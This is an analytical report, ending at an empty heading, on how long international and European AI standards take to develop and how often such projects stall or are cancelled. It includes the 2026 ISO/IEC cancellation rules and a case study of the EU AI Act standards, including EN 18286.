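# How long AI safety standards take to develop, and how many projects stall

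## How a standard is written, and when a project counts as finished, late, stalled or cancelled

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how people should build, test or run a product, a process or an organisation. Standards exist for plugs, shipping containers and hospital ventilators, and since about 2018 committees have also been writing them for artificial intelligence. These cover how to manage the risks of an AI system, how to assess whether a neural network is robust, and how a company should oversee the AI it uses. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but laws still rely on standards. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) point out in their guide to the Act's standards that someone still has to decide to whom the risk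 must be acceptable and how a company should judge it. The Act leaves that to technical experts on standards committees. If the experts take six years, or give up, companies and regulators have little more than the legal text to guide them.

### Who does the writing, and why it is slow

The most important worldwide bodies here are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. ISO and IEC run their AI work through a shared subcommittee called SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own standards programme. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write regional standards, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. Procedures vary between these bodies, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds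 that they all follow the same six broad stages, the first two being proposal and drafting.

Outside experts, not the staff of these organisations, write the text. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, according to Pouget and colleagues, so an employer or other sponsor has to cover their salary and travel, and the drafting competes with their ordinary jobs. The size of a committee also matters. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) lists 33 countries with full participation, 17 observers, 24 active projects and two plenary meetings a year, with more than 250 people attending the virtual ones. It lists training new editors as one of the problems of growth.

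A standard also needs consensus, which ISO/IEC (2026) define in the 21st edition of their procedural rulebook, the Directives, Part 1, as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. This is weaker than unanimity. A committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, they can record it and continue. The committee must also answer every comment. When a subject falls between two committees, both have to agree, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes joint committees as typically slower for that reason.

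### One project, stage by stage

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a standard for how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. It is a convenient project to follow, but SC 42 wrote it under an earlier edition of the rules, and the voting periods and thresholds given here are those in force in 2026.

A committee can first add an idea to its programme as a preliminary work item, an optional stage for subjects too immature to have target dates. The formal process starts with a new work item proposal. Countries vote on it for 12 weeks, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and in a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of those in favour must also commit to providing experts. This second requirement stops proposals that have enough votes but too few people to work on them. Once a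 proposal passes, it becomes a registered project with its own number. For 42001, the AI Standards Hub dates the pre-draft phase from 26 August 2020.

A working group then works on a draft, called the working draft, until its experts agree, without a ballot. Next, a committee draft goes to the committee's member countries for eight to 16 weeks of comments. The committee can repeat this step until the chair judges that there is consensus, or skip it if the experts already agree. The 42001 project had moved to the committee draft stage by September 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

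At the enquiry stage, every national body gets a complete draft and has 12 weeks to vote and comment on it. Approval needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against. The enquiry draft of 42001 dates from November 2022, at least 13 months after the committee draft. A draft that passes with no technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise it becomes a final draft and goes to another vote under the same thresholds. After that vote, nobody may change its technical content. The final vote now lasts six weeks, but in 2023 it lasted eight. Voting on the final draft of 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) ran from 6 October to 1 December, and the standard was published on 18 December.

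The whole process took about 173 weeks. The enquiry and final ballots normally take 20 weeks in total. Drafting, comments and office handling took up nearly all the remaining time.

### The two European steps

A European standard can pass through much the same stages, but it has no legal effect without an extra step before drafting and another after publication.

The first is the standardisation request, a formal order from the European Commission that names the parts of a law the standards must cover and sets a delivery date. CEN and CENELEC may refuse, but Pouget and colleagues note that they usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the date. The second is citation, the listing of a standard in the EU's Official Journal. After a standard is published, the Commission assesses whether it does what the request asked and fits the text of the law, and can list it if it does.

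Citation creates a presumption of conformity. If a company shows that its product meets the cited standard, regulators and courts presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that a company may still ignore the standard and argue its case from the law itself. A company that does so loses the presumption. A standard written at the Commission's request to support a law is called a harmonised standard.

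A standard can be published without being cited. If a working group cannot settle a controversy, it may drop the disputed material, and the standard may then fall short of the request.

### Which clock

How long a standard took depends on which start and end points are used. ISO/IEC 42001 was published 40 months after the pre-draft phase began and 13 months after the enquiry draft. Europe then adopted the same text as a European standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of that version, came out in May 2026. A Slovenian user who needed the European edition therefore waited 68 months from the start of the pre-draft phase.

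The starting point varies just as much. A preliminary item can now last up to 24 months before it becomes a proposal, and the ballot on the proposal adds another 12 weeks, so a project may be more than two years old when it is registered. A legal request can come even later. JTC 21 first met in June 2021, in anticipation of a request for AI Act standards that the Commission adopted only in May 2023, so counting from the request leaves out 23 months.

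The best way to compare projects is by the time from approved proposal to publication, since standards bodies record both dates. For a company that wants legal certainty, the relevant end date is when the standard is cited. A regulator may take longer still to build the standard into its inspections or approvals, and often no single date is recorded for that.

### Sorting the outcomes

| Outcome | Test |
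|---|---|
| Finished | The body has published the type of document that its members first approved |
| Converted | The body has published a lesser type of document instead |
| Late | The project is past its official date but still moves from stage to stage |
| Stalled | The project is still on the register, with no change of stage for 18 months |
| Cancelled | The body has formally removed the project without publishing it |

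A project counts as late on a given day if its due date has passed and it is still unfinished. ISO/IEC 42001 was due on 26 August 2023, so it was late on 1 October, but by Christmas it was finished, 16 weeks behind schedule. The consequences of being late depend on the standards body. When CEN and CENELEC miss a date in a Commission request, nothing happens automatically and the request stays in force. Under the ISO and IEC rules, head office removes a project once it passes its limit date.

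ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* gives each step a number, so some of these outcomes can be identified from a project's code. A project at 20.00 is newly registered, 30.92 means that a committee draft has gone back to the working group, 60.60 means publication, and a code ending in .98, from 20.98 to 50.98, means deletion. A code of 10.98 marks a rejected proposal, which never became a project and should not count as a cancelled one. Preliminary items that never advance should also be counted separately.

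No code marks a project as stalled, so outsiders have to infer it from dates. The project list that ISO (2026) circulates gives the time since registration and the time since the current stage began. The 18-month threshold is a convention, and it works better late in a project than early. Eighteen months without recorded progress after an enquiry vote is hard to explain by procedure. But a busy group can easily need that long for a working draft, and a committee on its third committee draft is still formally in the same stage as on its first, so the test will count some slow projects as stalled.

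The usual alternative to cancelling a project is to convert it into a lesser document, either a Technical Specification or a Technical Report. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, as a full standard does, but it needs only an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote, with no enquiry among all countries. The ISO/IEC rules allow conversion to a Technical Specification when a committee cannot resolve the technical issues in time, after a failed enquiry, or after a failed final vote. A Technical Report can contain only information, not requirements or recommendations, and needs only a simple majority. Conversions are worth counting separately because a project that set out to produce a standard and ended with a report has not delivered a text to certify against, even though it led to a publication.

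Three other habits of record-keeping distort the totals:

- When a committee splits a project into parts, the rules require it to cancel the original. The register then shows a cancellation, although the work goes on under new numbers.
- If a committee revives a cancelled project, it needs a new approval and gets a new registration date. Unless someone links the two entries, a single effort of seven years can look like one failure and one quick success.
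- Adoptions swell the published column. *Lost in Vagueness* counted 25 ongoing activities and 15 published standards in JTC 21's programme, but the count includes ISO/IEC standards that CEN and CENELEC took over ready-made.

### The 2026 cancellation rules

Until recently, ISO and IEC projects had a general limit of five years. ISO also ran tracks of different lengths. An undated ISO planner shows tracks of two, three and four years, with warnings at certain months that missing a date could lead to cancellation. The 2026 Directives replace these limits with a single one. ISO (2026) told its members in a letter dated 1 May that the Directives would be published on 1 July and take effect on 5 October 2026.

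Under clause 2.1.6.1, head office automatically cancels any project that has been in the work programme for more than 36 months without reaching approval, the final draft stage. It also cancels any project that has not reached enquiry six months before that limit (by month 30). The committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, but only for a full International Standard or, as ISO adds, an amendment to one. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count towards these limits.

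If a project needs just one committee draft and everyone uses the full time that the rules allow, the fixed steps take 64 of the 156 weeks: 16 for comments, four for compiling them, 16 for preparing the enquiry draft, 12 for the vote and 16 for the final text. That leaves about 92 weeks for writing the working draft and for any further round of comments. A project can pass the month-30 test and still run out of time. If it enters enquiry on the last permitted day, it has about 26 weeks left, but the vote and the preparation of the final text may together take 28.

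The clause that sets the limit exempts only preliminary items. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡 [Hamaoka], 2026), a set of slides by a Japanese member of the team that maintains the Directives, explicitly applies the limit to Technical Reports. Documents other than full International Standards have a stricter deadline, since they cannot get the extension. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a July 2026 blog post by a long-time member of the ISO/IEC security subcommittee, takes the limit to apply only to full International Standards, which is almost certainly wrong.

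Under clause 2.2.4, preliminary items that do not reach the proposal stage within 24 months are automatically removed from the programme. Items that already existed when the rules came into force have a transition period until April 2027. According to 濱岡, the 36-month limit also applies to running projects from 5 October 2026, and those that already had an extension move to a limit of 36 months plus 12. Every project must also be in a working group by April 2027, or ISO will cancel it. Cancellation counts for late 2026 and 2027 will therefore include projects cancelled because the rules changed, and will not be directly comparable with the counts for earlier years.

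## How long standards take in general, and how many are dropped

A forecast for an AI standard needs a base rate, and standards in general have a much longer record than AI standards. The European figures have the clearest breakdown. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), a harmonised standard takes six years on average, about three of them for drafting and building consensus. The regulation, which has governed the Commission's dealings with the standards bodies since January 2013, was partly meant to speed up delivery, and the Commission judges it "moderately effective" at doing so.

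### Where the six years go

The Commission broke the average down in slides for national governments, *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (Council of the EU, 2025). The figures below are in years.

| Step | Before the regulation | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission prepares and adopts the request | 0.8 to 1 | 1.7 |
| The standards bodies accept it | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Committees draft the standard | 2.9 to 5 | 3.1 |
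| The standards bodies offer the finished text for citation | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| The Commission cites it | not available | 0.9 |
| Total | 9.5 to 11.8 | 6.1 |

The total has fallen by between 3.4 and 5.7 years, and a single step explains most or all of the fall. Standards bodies used to take 5.4 years to offer a finished standard to the Commission, and they now take about three months. It is much less clear that drafting has sped up. At 3.1 years it sits near the bottom of the old range, but if the low estimate for the old system is right, committees now write slightly more slowly than they did. The Commission certainly takes longer to prepare a request. So the reform period mostly cleared a queue in the paperwork, and that gain is not available a second time. (The old totals contain no figure for citation, so the real improvement may be somewhat larger than it looks.)

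The 6.1-year average covers only standards that the Commission requested and later cited. Around 20% of European standards result from Commission requests, according to the European Parliament's *European standardisation* (2015), a summary of a Commission report. That share may have risen since then, because newer digital laws rely on harmonised standards. The average also excludes requested standards that the Commission declined to cite or that a committee abandoned.

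The steps can also overlap. Committees start work early when they expect a request, although CEN and CENELEC say they cannot begin drafting until the Commission has finished with it. JTC 21, the European AI committee, first met 23 months before the Commission adopted the request for the AI Act. For a project like that, adding up the average length of each step overstates the calendar time from the start of the request to citation.

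The last two steps, which together take 1.2 years, involve no writing, so a newly cited standard describes technical practice from at least 14 months earlier. This delay matters little for pressure vessels but more for AI. The Commission notes that most cited standards are more than five years old.

### Drafting on its own

Drafting time is the more useful figure for most comparisons with AI projects, because it leaves out the steps that only a Commission request adds. *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, a 2026 policy brief from CEN and CENELEC, gives average drafting times for 2024 by where the text originated. Among standards that originated in Europe, harmonised ones took 3.06 years to draft and others took 2.58. Among those based on ISO or IEC work, harmonised ones took 4.44 years and others took 2.66.

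Starting from an international text adds an average of about a month to an ordinary European standard and nearly 17 months to a harmonised one. CEN and CENELEC attribute the longer delay to the extra checks that harmonised drafts go through. Harmonised standards also deal with regulated products, where everyone on the committee has more at stake, and this may contribute to the delay. Whatever the cause, a forecaster should not assume that starting from an existing international text saves time when the resulting standard has to satisfy EU law.

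The figures from the Commission and from CEN and CENELEC do not fit together perfectly. If the Commission's average covered both kinds of harmonised standard, it should fall between 3.06 and 4.44 years, and it would be 3.1 only if fewer than one in 14 of the standards built on ISO or IEC work, which seems low. The Commission's sample may differ, for instance by including standards from ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards. It is safer to use 3.1 years for standards developed in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on ISO or IEC work. With the other steps unchanged, a harmonised standard based on ISO or IEC work then takes about 7.4 years from request to citation.

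A committee that wants to finish sooner can aim for a Technical Specification from the outset. CEN and CENELEC say one takes 24 months on average and could take 18. The average is only seven months shorter than for an ordinary standard developed in Europe, and a Technical Specification cannot become a harmonised standard, so it brings no presumption of conformity. Its larger advantage is that it needs less agreement, which helps a project that might otherwise never finish.

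None of these averages comes with a spread, so they don't show how much a single project is likely to differ from the average. An average of 3.06 years could describe a programme in which nearly every standard takes about three years, or one in which half take 18 months and the other half take more than four and a half years.

### The dispute over "eight years"

How long standards take has become a political issue in Brussels. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, places delays in standard-setting fifth among the "Terrible Ten", the Commission's list of the worst barriers in the single market. The Parliament's internal market committee discussed the list with Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, on 24 March 2026, and it was claimed during the discussion that a standard takes eight years on average.

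CEN and CENELEC objected to the eight-year figure in the policy brief and in a news item, *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market*. They cited the Commission's figure of 6.1 years and noted that drafting takes only part of that time. They did not trace the eight years to a source. On the published evidence, eight years is too high as an average for all harmonised standards, but it is close for those that build on ISO or IEC work, for which the same data imply 7.4 years. The people who quoted eight years may have been thinking of slow cases like these, which are common enough that CEN and CENELEC report them as a separate category.

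CEN and CENELEC account for 57% of the 6.1 years. Drafting takes 51%, and the rest of their share is the month they take to accept a request and the roughly three months they take to offer the finished text. The brief's claim that they account for around half of the total time and have no control over the rest leaves out those last two steps. For a standard based on ISO or IEC work, their share is about 65%. The Commission's share is large, but smaller than theirs in both cases.

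Both sides have since shortened the final steps. CEN and CENELEC report that the Commission's citation time fell to 0.7 years in 2026, and that since 2025 they have offered standards for citation as soon as they publish them instead of in quarterly batches. Batching delayed a standard by about six weeks on average, so ending it probably does not remove the whole 0.3 years. If drafting and requests take as long as before, the current average should be between 5.6 and 5.8 years.

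In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation, which it estimates would cut the average development time from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The regulation would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or very specialised. It would also allow wider use of specifications from outside the standardisation system, and of interim documents that companies could use to support conformity until the full standard is finished.

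Four years is ambitious. If drafting still takes 3.1 years, the request, acceptance, offer and citation would have to fit into 0.9 years, which is how long citation alone took in 2024. Either committees will have to write faster, or part of the gain will come from interim documents, which would shorten a company's wait but not the project itself. The estimate is also the Commission's own forecast for a proposed law. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Four years is therefore not a suitable base rate for an AI standard that is already under way.

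### ISO's average, and how ISO brought it down

ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 19*, a 2003 newsletter from its technical management board, reported that standards published in 2002 had taken 3.6 years on average and that development times had visibly fallen. The average is too old to use as a current rate, but ISO's explanation of the fall is still instructive.

One of the main reasons, in ISO's view, was that projects had started from more mature documents, so some of the writing was done before the measured time began. A presentation attached to the newsletter also recommended a preliminary stage in which committees could deal with new items before registering them as active projects. That may well be good management, but it means that a shorter average time for registered projects does not necessarily shorten the wait for people who want the standard.

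ISO warned that some projects had exceeded the maximum time, been cancelled, and later returned to the programme. It did not say how many, but even a few would noticeably raise the average. The overall limit at the time was seven years. If five in every 100 standards published in 2002 had each lost seven years of earlier work from the record, the true average would have been 3.95 years.

From September 2003, ISO sorted new projects into tracks of two, three or four years. It also cut the time limits before cancellation, from seven years to five overall and from three years to two for projects with no change of stage code. The two-year limit is six months longer than the 18 months used in this report to define a stalled project.

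Under the 2026 rules, a committee has 36 months to get its final draft registered, with a possible extension of up to 12 months. The old target was month 30 on the default three-year track and month 43 on the four-year track for complex projects. The average project of 2002 took 3.6 years from registration to publication. If the last stage took six months, as in the default plan, the project would have reached its final draft at about month 37. ISO would cancel such a project under today's rules unless the committee asked for more time.

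Later evidence on ISO's speed is more limited. In its *Annual report 2019*, ISO says it reduced document processing time and published more standards than in any previous year. But processing time is not the same as project time, and the number of standards published doesn't show how many projects were abandoned.

The 2.66 years that CEN and CENELEC report for ordinary standards based on ISO or IEC work is a poor substitute for a more recent ISO average. Europe sometimes adopts an international standard after ISO has published it, and the European drafting time may then leave out years of work elsewhere. An individual project with known dates is a better check. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, took 3.3 years from the start of its pre-draft phase, slightly less than was typical in 2002.

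### What an average over published standards leaves out

These averages cover only finished standards, and someone waiting for a standard does not know whether it will be finished.

In a hypothetical group of ten projects that start in the same month, six become standards, after 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 4 years. The committee cancels two in year five, and two are still on the register after six years. The published standards took three years on average, but only four of the ten projects had produced a standard by the end of year three, and it took three and a half years for half of them to do so. After six years, 60% have produced a standard. The three-year average would be the same if the committee had started another ten projects and cancelled them all.

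Cancellation can also lower the average directly. Suppose five projects would take two, three, four, five and seven years. If all of them finish, the average is 4.2 years. If head office cancels any project older than six years, the seven-year project is never published and the average falls to 3.5 years. That is a drop of more than eight months, although no standard was finished any sooner. The same will happen to ISO and IEC averages over the next few years, because projects that hit the new limit will no longer be able to finish late and count towards the average. A lower average for standards published in 2028, say, will be weak evidence that committees have sped up unless the number of cancellations is reported alongside it.

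Slow projects can leave the sample in other ways. The 2003 presentation listed a committee's options when it missed the target date for its enquiry draft. An acceptable and mature text could still go forward as an enquiry draft, a sound text that was not mature enough could become a Technical Specification, and a text that was not acceptable as either kind of standard but still interesting could become a Technical Report. The committee could also ask the management board for an exception or delete the project. Only slow projects with a late enquiry draft or an exception can still become full standards and count toward the average for them.

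Average development times can also look too short for young committees, which include nearly all those working on AI. SC 42 first met in April 2018, so any standard that it started itself and published by April 2021 must have taken three years or less. An average over its early publications would have been short however badly the rest of the programme was going. The bias shrinks as a committee ages, and statistical methods can correct for unfinished projects, but they need the start dates of both finished and unfinished projects.

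### Counting the projects that were dropped

None of the averages above comes with a completion rate. ISO's average of 3.6 years would be the same whether ISO had dropped one project in 20 or one in two. Finding the rate means following every project that started in a given period to its outcome, which requires a register that keeps records of dropped projects.

The project statistics that ISO defines for its members cover only the beginning of that process. They give the number of new projects each national body has proposed, by year, sector and type of document. They also give the number of projects started in a given year and the share that use ISO's online drafting tool. They do not show how many projects were finished or cancelled. The stage codes distinguish published projects from deleted ones, so they could supply these figures, but someone would have to link the two sets of records.

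ETSI sorts its register by outcome, which makes dropped projects easier to count. Its portal has separate lists for work items that are published, on schedule, overdue or stopped, and another for "Candidates for Stopping". This last list is unusual and useful because it shows outsiders which projects ETSI considers to be in trouble while they are still active. ETSI keeps proposed items that it rejected or did not pursue apart from stopped ones, so they can be left out of the failure rate.

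Few standards bodies work as openly as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The economist Timothy Simcoe has used its records to study delay there in detail. But the IETF's completion rate depends heavily on which drafts are counted. Its working documents are called Internet-Drafts, and its finished ones are called RFCs. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors renew or replace it. Many drafts are one person's idea that no group ever took up, so they are more like rejected ISO proposals than cancelled ISO projects. Drafts that an IETF working group has formally adopted are more comparable to registered projects.

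When an IETF working group adopts a draft, the text usually gets a new name, so a count by name will record one continuous effort as an expired document and a new one. Some RFCs are not standards and only give information or describe an experiment, so counting every RFC as a success gives a rate too high to compare with the share of ISO projects that end as full International Standards.

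## The European standards for the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The standards for the EU's AI Act are a good test of these averages because the European Commission ordered a whole set at once, with a due date, and the people responsible then publicly forecast several times when they would finish. By early December 2026, one standard from the set had reached citation, more than 17 months after the original due date.

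### A request for a law that was still changing

The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021, and JTC 21 first met that June. Pouget and colleagues date the Commission's first draft of a standardisation request to 20 May 2022 and the adopted version to 22 May 2023. The request concerned the duties of companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, lists ten areas that it covered: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All the requested work was due on 30 April 2025.

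That gave the committee 23 months. At the average drafting time of 3.1 years, a standard begun when the request was adopted would be finished in late June 2026, about 14 months after the due date. The committee had to meet that due date in all ten areas at once.

JTC 21 had a head start of nearly two years, but its value was limited because the legal text could still change until the final Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The experts then had less than ten months until the due date. In September 2024 the committee reported as a milestone that all its projects for the request had passed the approval stage and entered drafting. This was 39 months after its first meeting and about seven months before the due date.

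The Commission also had to replace the standardisation request, because the 2023 version predated the final law. It notified a draft of the new request on 14 January 2025 and adopted it in June, with the same scope and a new due date of 31 August 2025. That date had legal meaning but was useless as a forecast, because the committee could not have met it. CEN and CENELEC had already told the press in April that some of the work would run into 2026.

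### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025, less than three months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in the set. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards worked together, and their structure and scope. The last two concern the design of the whole set, so the working groups could not solve them by each revising its own draft.

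The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in general. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product and not to the company's skills or resources. This suits fields with settled measurements, such as food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million. Pouget and colleagues think the AI experts are unlikely to find comparable numbers, because the Act covers too many kinds of system and nobody has decades of experience with them. A standard for AI will have to rely partly on expert judgement, which reviewers using this checklist will often object to.

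Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The Commission decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not cover this requirement, because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differ fundamentally from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard. Following the European edition of 42001 does not give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act.

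The workload was heavy enough that in March 2025 JTC 21 published a health and safety paper with tips for experts on managing stress, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee. A second paper suggested ways to run meetings with many experts.

### The forecasts

Officials and committee leaders gave seven completion dates between 2023 and 2025, counting the due dates in the two requests.

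| Date of forecast | Source of forecast | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission, in the first request | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | Chair of JTC 21 | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | Chair of JTC 21 | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | During 2025, and partly 2026 for some texts |
| May 2025 | Internal JTC 21 timeline, according to press reports | Soon after 2 August 2026 for most texts |
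| June 2025 | Commission, in the amended request | 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | Technical boards of CEN and CENELEC | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

Excluding the two requests, each forecast was later than the one before. If revisions were equally likely to go in either direction, four later dates in a row would occur about one time in 16. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with forecasters repeatedly correcting for the last delay without allowing for the next one. The chair's date was about 16 months away in August 2024, and the boards' date was about 14 months away in October 2025, so 14 months of work had brought the expected finish only two months closer.

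Unlike the other forecasts, the one from May 2025 came from an internal timeline that the committee had not meant to publish. In April, CEN and CENELEC had publicly described a programme that would mostly finish in 2025. A month later, journalists reported that, under the internal timeline, most of the standards would be ready only after the Act's main duties had begun to apply. Those standards would cover only part of the legal requirements, and full coverage would come much later.

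Forecasts of the next step were also too optimistic. In April 2025 the newsletter forecast that drafts would enter public consultation one after another over the summer, but the first entered on 30 October. Later that year, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* forecast that the risk management draft would follow soon, but it had still not done so in February 2026.

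### The exceptional measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee JTC 21, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and changed the procedure for developing these standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main measures.

The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to enquiry. The boards also allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to skip the formal vote, normally the last chance for countries to reject a text. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard and begin work on that version immediately after publication.

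Unlike the similar shortcut at ISO and IEC, this one would apply even if countries had asked for many technical changes.

Committee members had reasons to object to both parts. Experts who had worked on a text for years would hand it to a smaller group and get it back nearly finished, with a chance to comment but much less control over the wording. A country with a serious technical complaint would have to wait for the next edition, while companies began to build their compliance around the current one. Consumer groups and trade unions, which have few experts to spare, would need to keep them on the project for another round.

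CEN and CENELEC replied to such concerns in advance. They called the decision exceptional and temporary, said they had consulted the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and pointed out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, since a few people have to settle the wording of any text and the countries still vote on it afterwards. It is a weaker defence of skipping the formal vote, because an open enquiry is worth less to commenters if nobody has to act on their comments before publication.

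### How EN 18286 got through

The first draft to go to enquiry after the boards' decision was prEN 18286, on quality management ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It sets out how a provider of AI systems should organise its procedures and responsibilities to meet Article 17.

The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft failed. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), too few national members voted in favour, and the draft also fell short of the required share of votes weighted by population. Countries submitted 1,288 comments.

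The new procedure may have contributed to this result. A country that likes a draft but wants changes can normally vote yes, attach its comments and expect the committee to deal with them before the formal vote. Under the October measures, a successful enquiry would have postponed those comments to the next edition, so a country that wanted changes in the current edition had a reason to vote no. It is unclear how many countries voted no for this reason, and the number of comments suggests that many had problems with the text itself. But the shortcut depends on a yes vote, so giving countries a reason to vote no could easily make it save less time than its designers hoped.

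The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the working group scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March to discuss the answers still in dispute. The standard was the first under the exceptional measures, which were meant to remove the formal vote, but it still went through one. The vote closed on 11 June, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing of the standard by the distributor iTeh Standards. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, more than five months after the enquiry closed, and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

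The Commission quickly cited the standard in the Official Journal. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which lists it, appeared there on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The presumption of conformity dates from that day. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reported that the public announcement came on 19 October.

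Only 94 days passed between adoption and citation, compared with an average of 1.2 years in 2024. One likely reason is that the Commission assessed the AI standards itself instead of hiring outside consultants as it does for some other laws. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act, and it credits their presence with catching problems early.

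Some of the time saved may now be spent at an earlier stage. JTC 21 now sends its drafts to the Commission before enquiry. The working group finished the draft on risk management in December 2025, and two months later the draft was still waiting to enter enquiry.

### Three clocks

The time to the first citation depends on where the count begins.

| Start | Years until citation on 14 October 2026 |
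|---|---|
| First meeting of JTC 21, June 2021 | 5.3 |
| First draft of the request, 20 May 2022 | 4.4 |
| Adopted request, 22 May 2023 | 3.4 |

All three counts are shorter than the Commission's average of 6.1 years, but that average includes the time the Commission spends preparing a request. The count from the draft request is therefore the closest match, though it is slightly too short because officials must have begun work before releasing a draft. If they began on the day the Commission proposed the Act, the total would be 5.5 years. A comparable figure for EN 18286 is between 4.4 and 5.5 years, roughly seven to 20 months below the average.

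Almost none of that time saving came from faster drafting. EN 18286 took 3.1 years from the adopted request to the adopted standard, the same as the average for drafting alone, even though the committee already existed when the request arrived. Fast citation saved about 11 months, which was most of the gain. The rest came from the request, which may have taken less time than usual to prepare.

EN 18286 was also the first standard in its set to be finished, so the others will all take longer. For any standard from the same request that was still unfinished on 5 December 2026, 3.5 years had passed since the request was adopted, already longer than drafting takes on average.

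### The other standards

The latest reports on what stage the standards have reached come from ETUC's February newsletter and from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's government published in July.

| Area | Text | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | With the Commission before enquiry in February; in development in July |
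| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Under revision in February, to reach the Commission by 15 June; in development in July |
| Bias, in data and in models | prEN 18283 | Same as for datasets |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | With the Commission before enquiry in February; in development in July |
| Logging, developed jointly with ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 24970 | In enquiry until 10 February; in development in July |
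| Transparency | prEN 18229-1, later listed as Part 2 | With the Commission before enquiry in February; in development in July |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-1, later listed as Part 3 | With the Commission before enquiry in February; in development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | About to go to the Commission in February; absent from the July list |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July |
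| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July |

Two more texts cover how to measure accuracy in particular kinds of system. ISO/IEC 23282, on natural language, had passed a vote with comments by February. The text on computer vision, prEN 18281, was still in development in July.

The two sources differ on how prEN 18229 is divided. In February it had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The Luxembourg list shows three parts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight, and none for accuracy or robustness. The committee may have reorganised the text in the spring, or the list may be wrong.

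These projects are late, but not all of them have stalled. All had entered drafting by September 2024, and 18 months later, in March 2026, most of those developed in Europe had not reached enquiry. A test based only on the main stages would have counted those as stalled. But the groups working on datasets and bias had spent three days in Delft in January going through both texts, and prEN 18229 had just been through a round of comments and replies. The cybersecurity and conformity assessment drafts are harder to judge, because the February newsletter didn't list a stage for either.

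The boards' target of the fourth quarter of 2026 looks very tight for the drafts on datasets and bias. EN 18286 took more than eight months from the start of its enquiry to adoption. At that pace, a draft that reached the Commission in mid-June and entered enquiry the same day would be finished in late February 2027. The two drafts could meet the target only if they passed their enquiries at the first attempt and skipped the formal vote.

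In July 2026, JTC 21 had 35 standards in development and 18 published, up from 25 and 15 in the earlier count. The published total includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which are much easier to agree on than a text that regulators will rely on.

### The postponement of the Act

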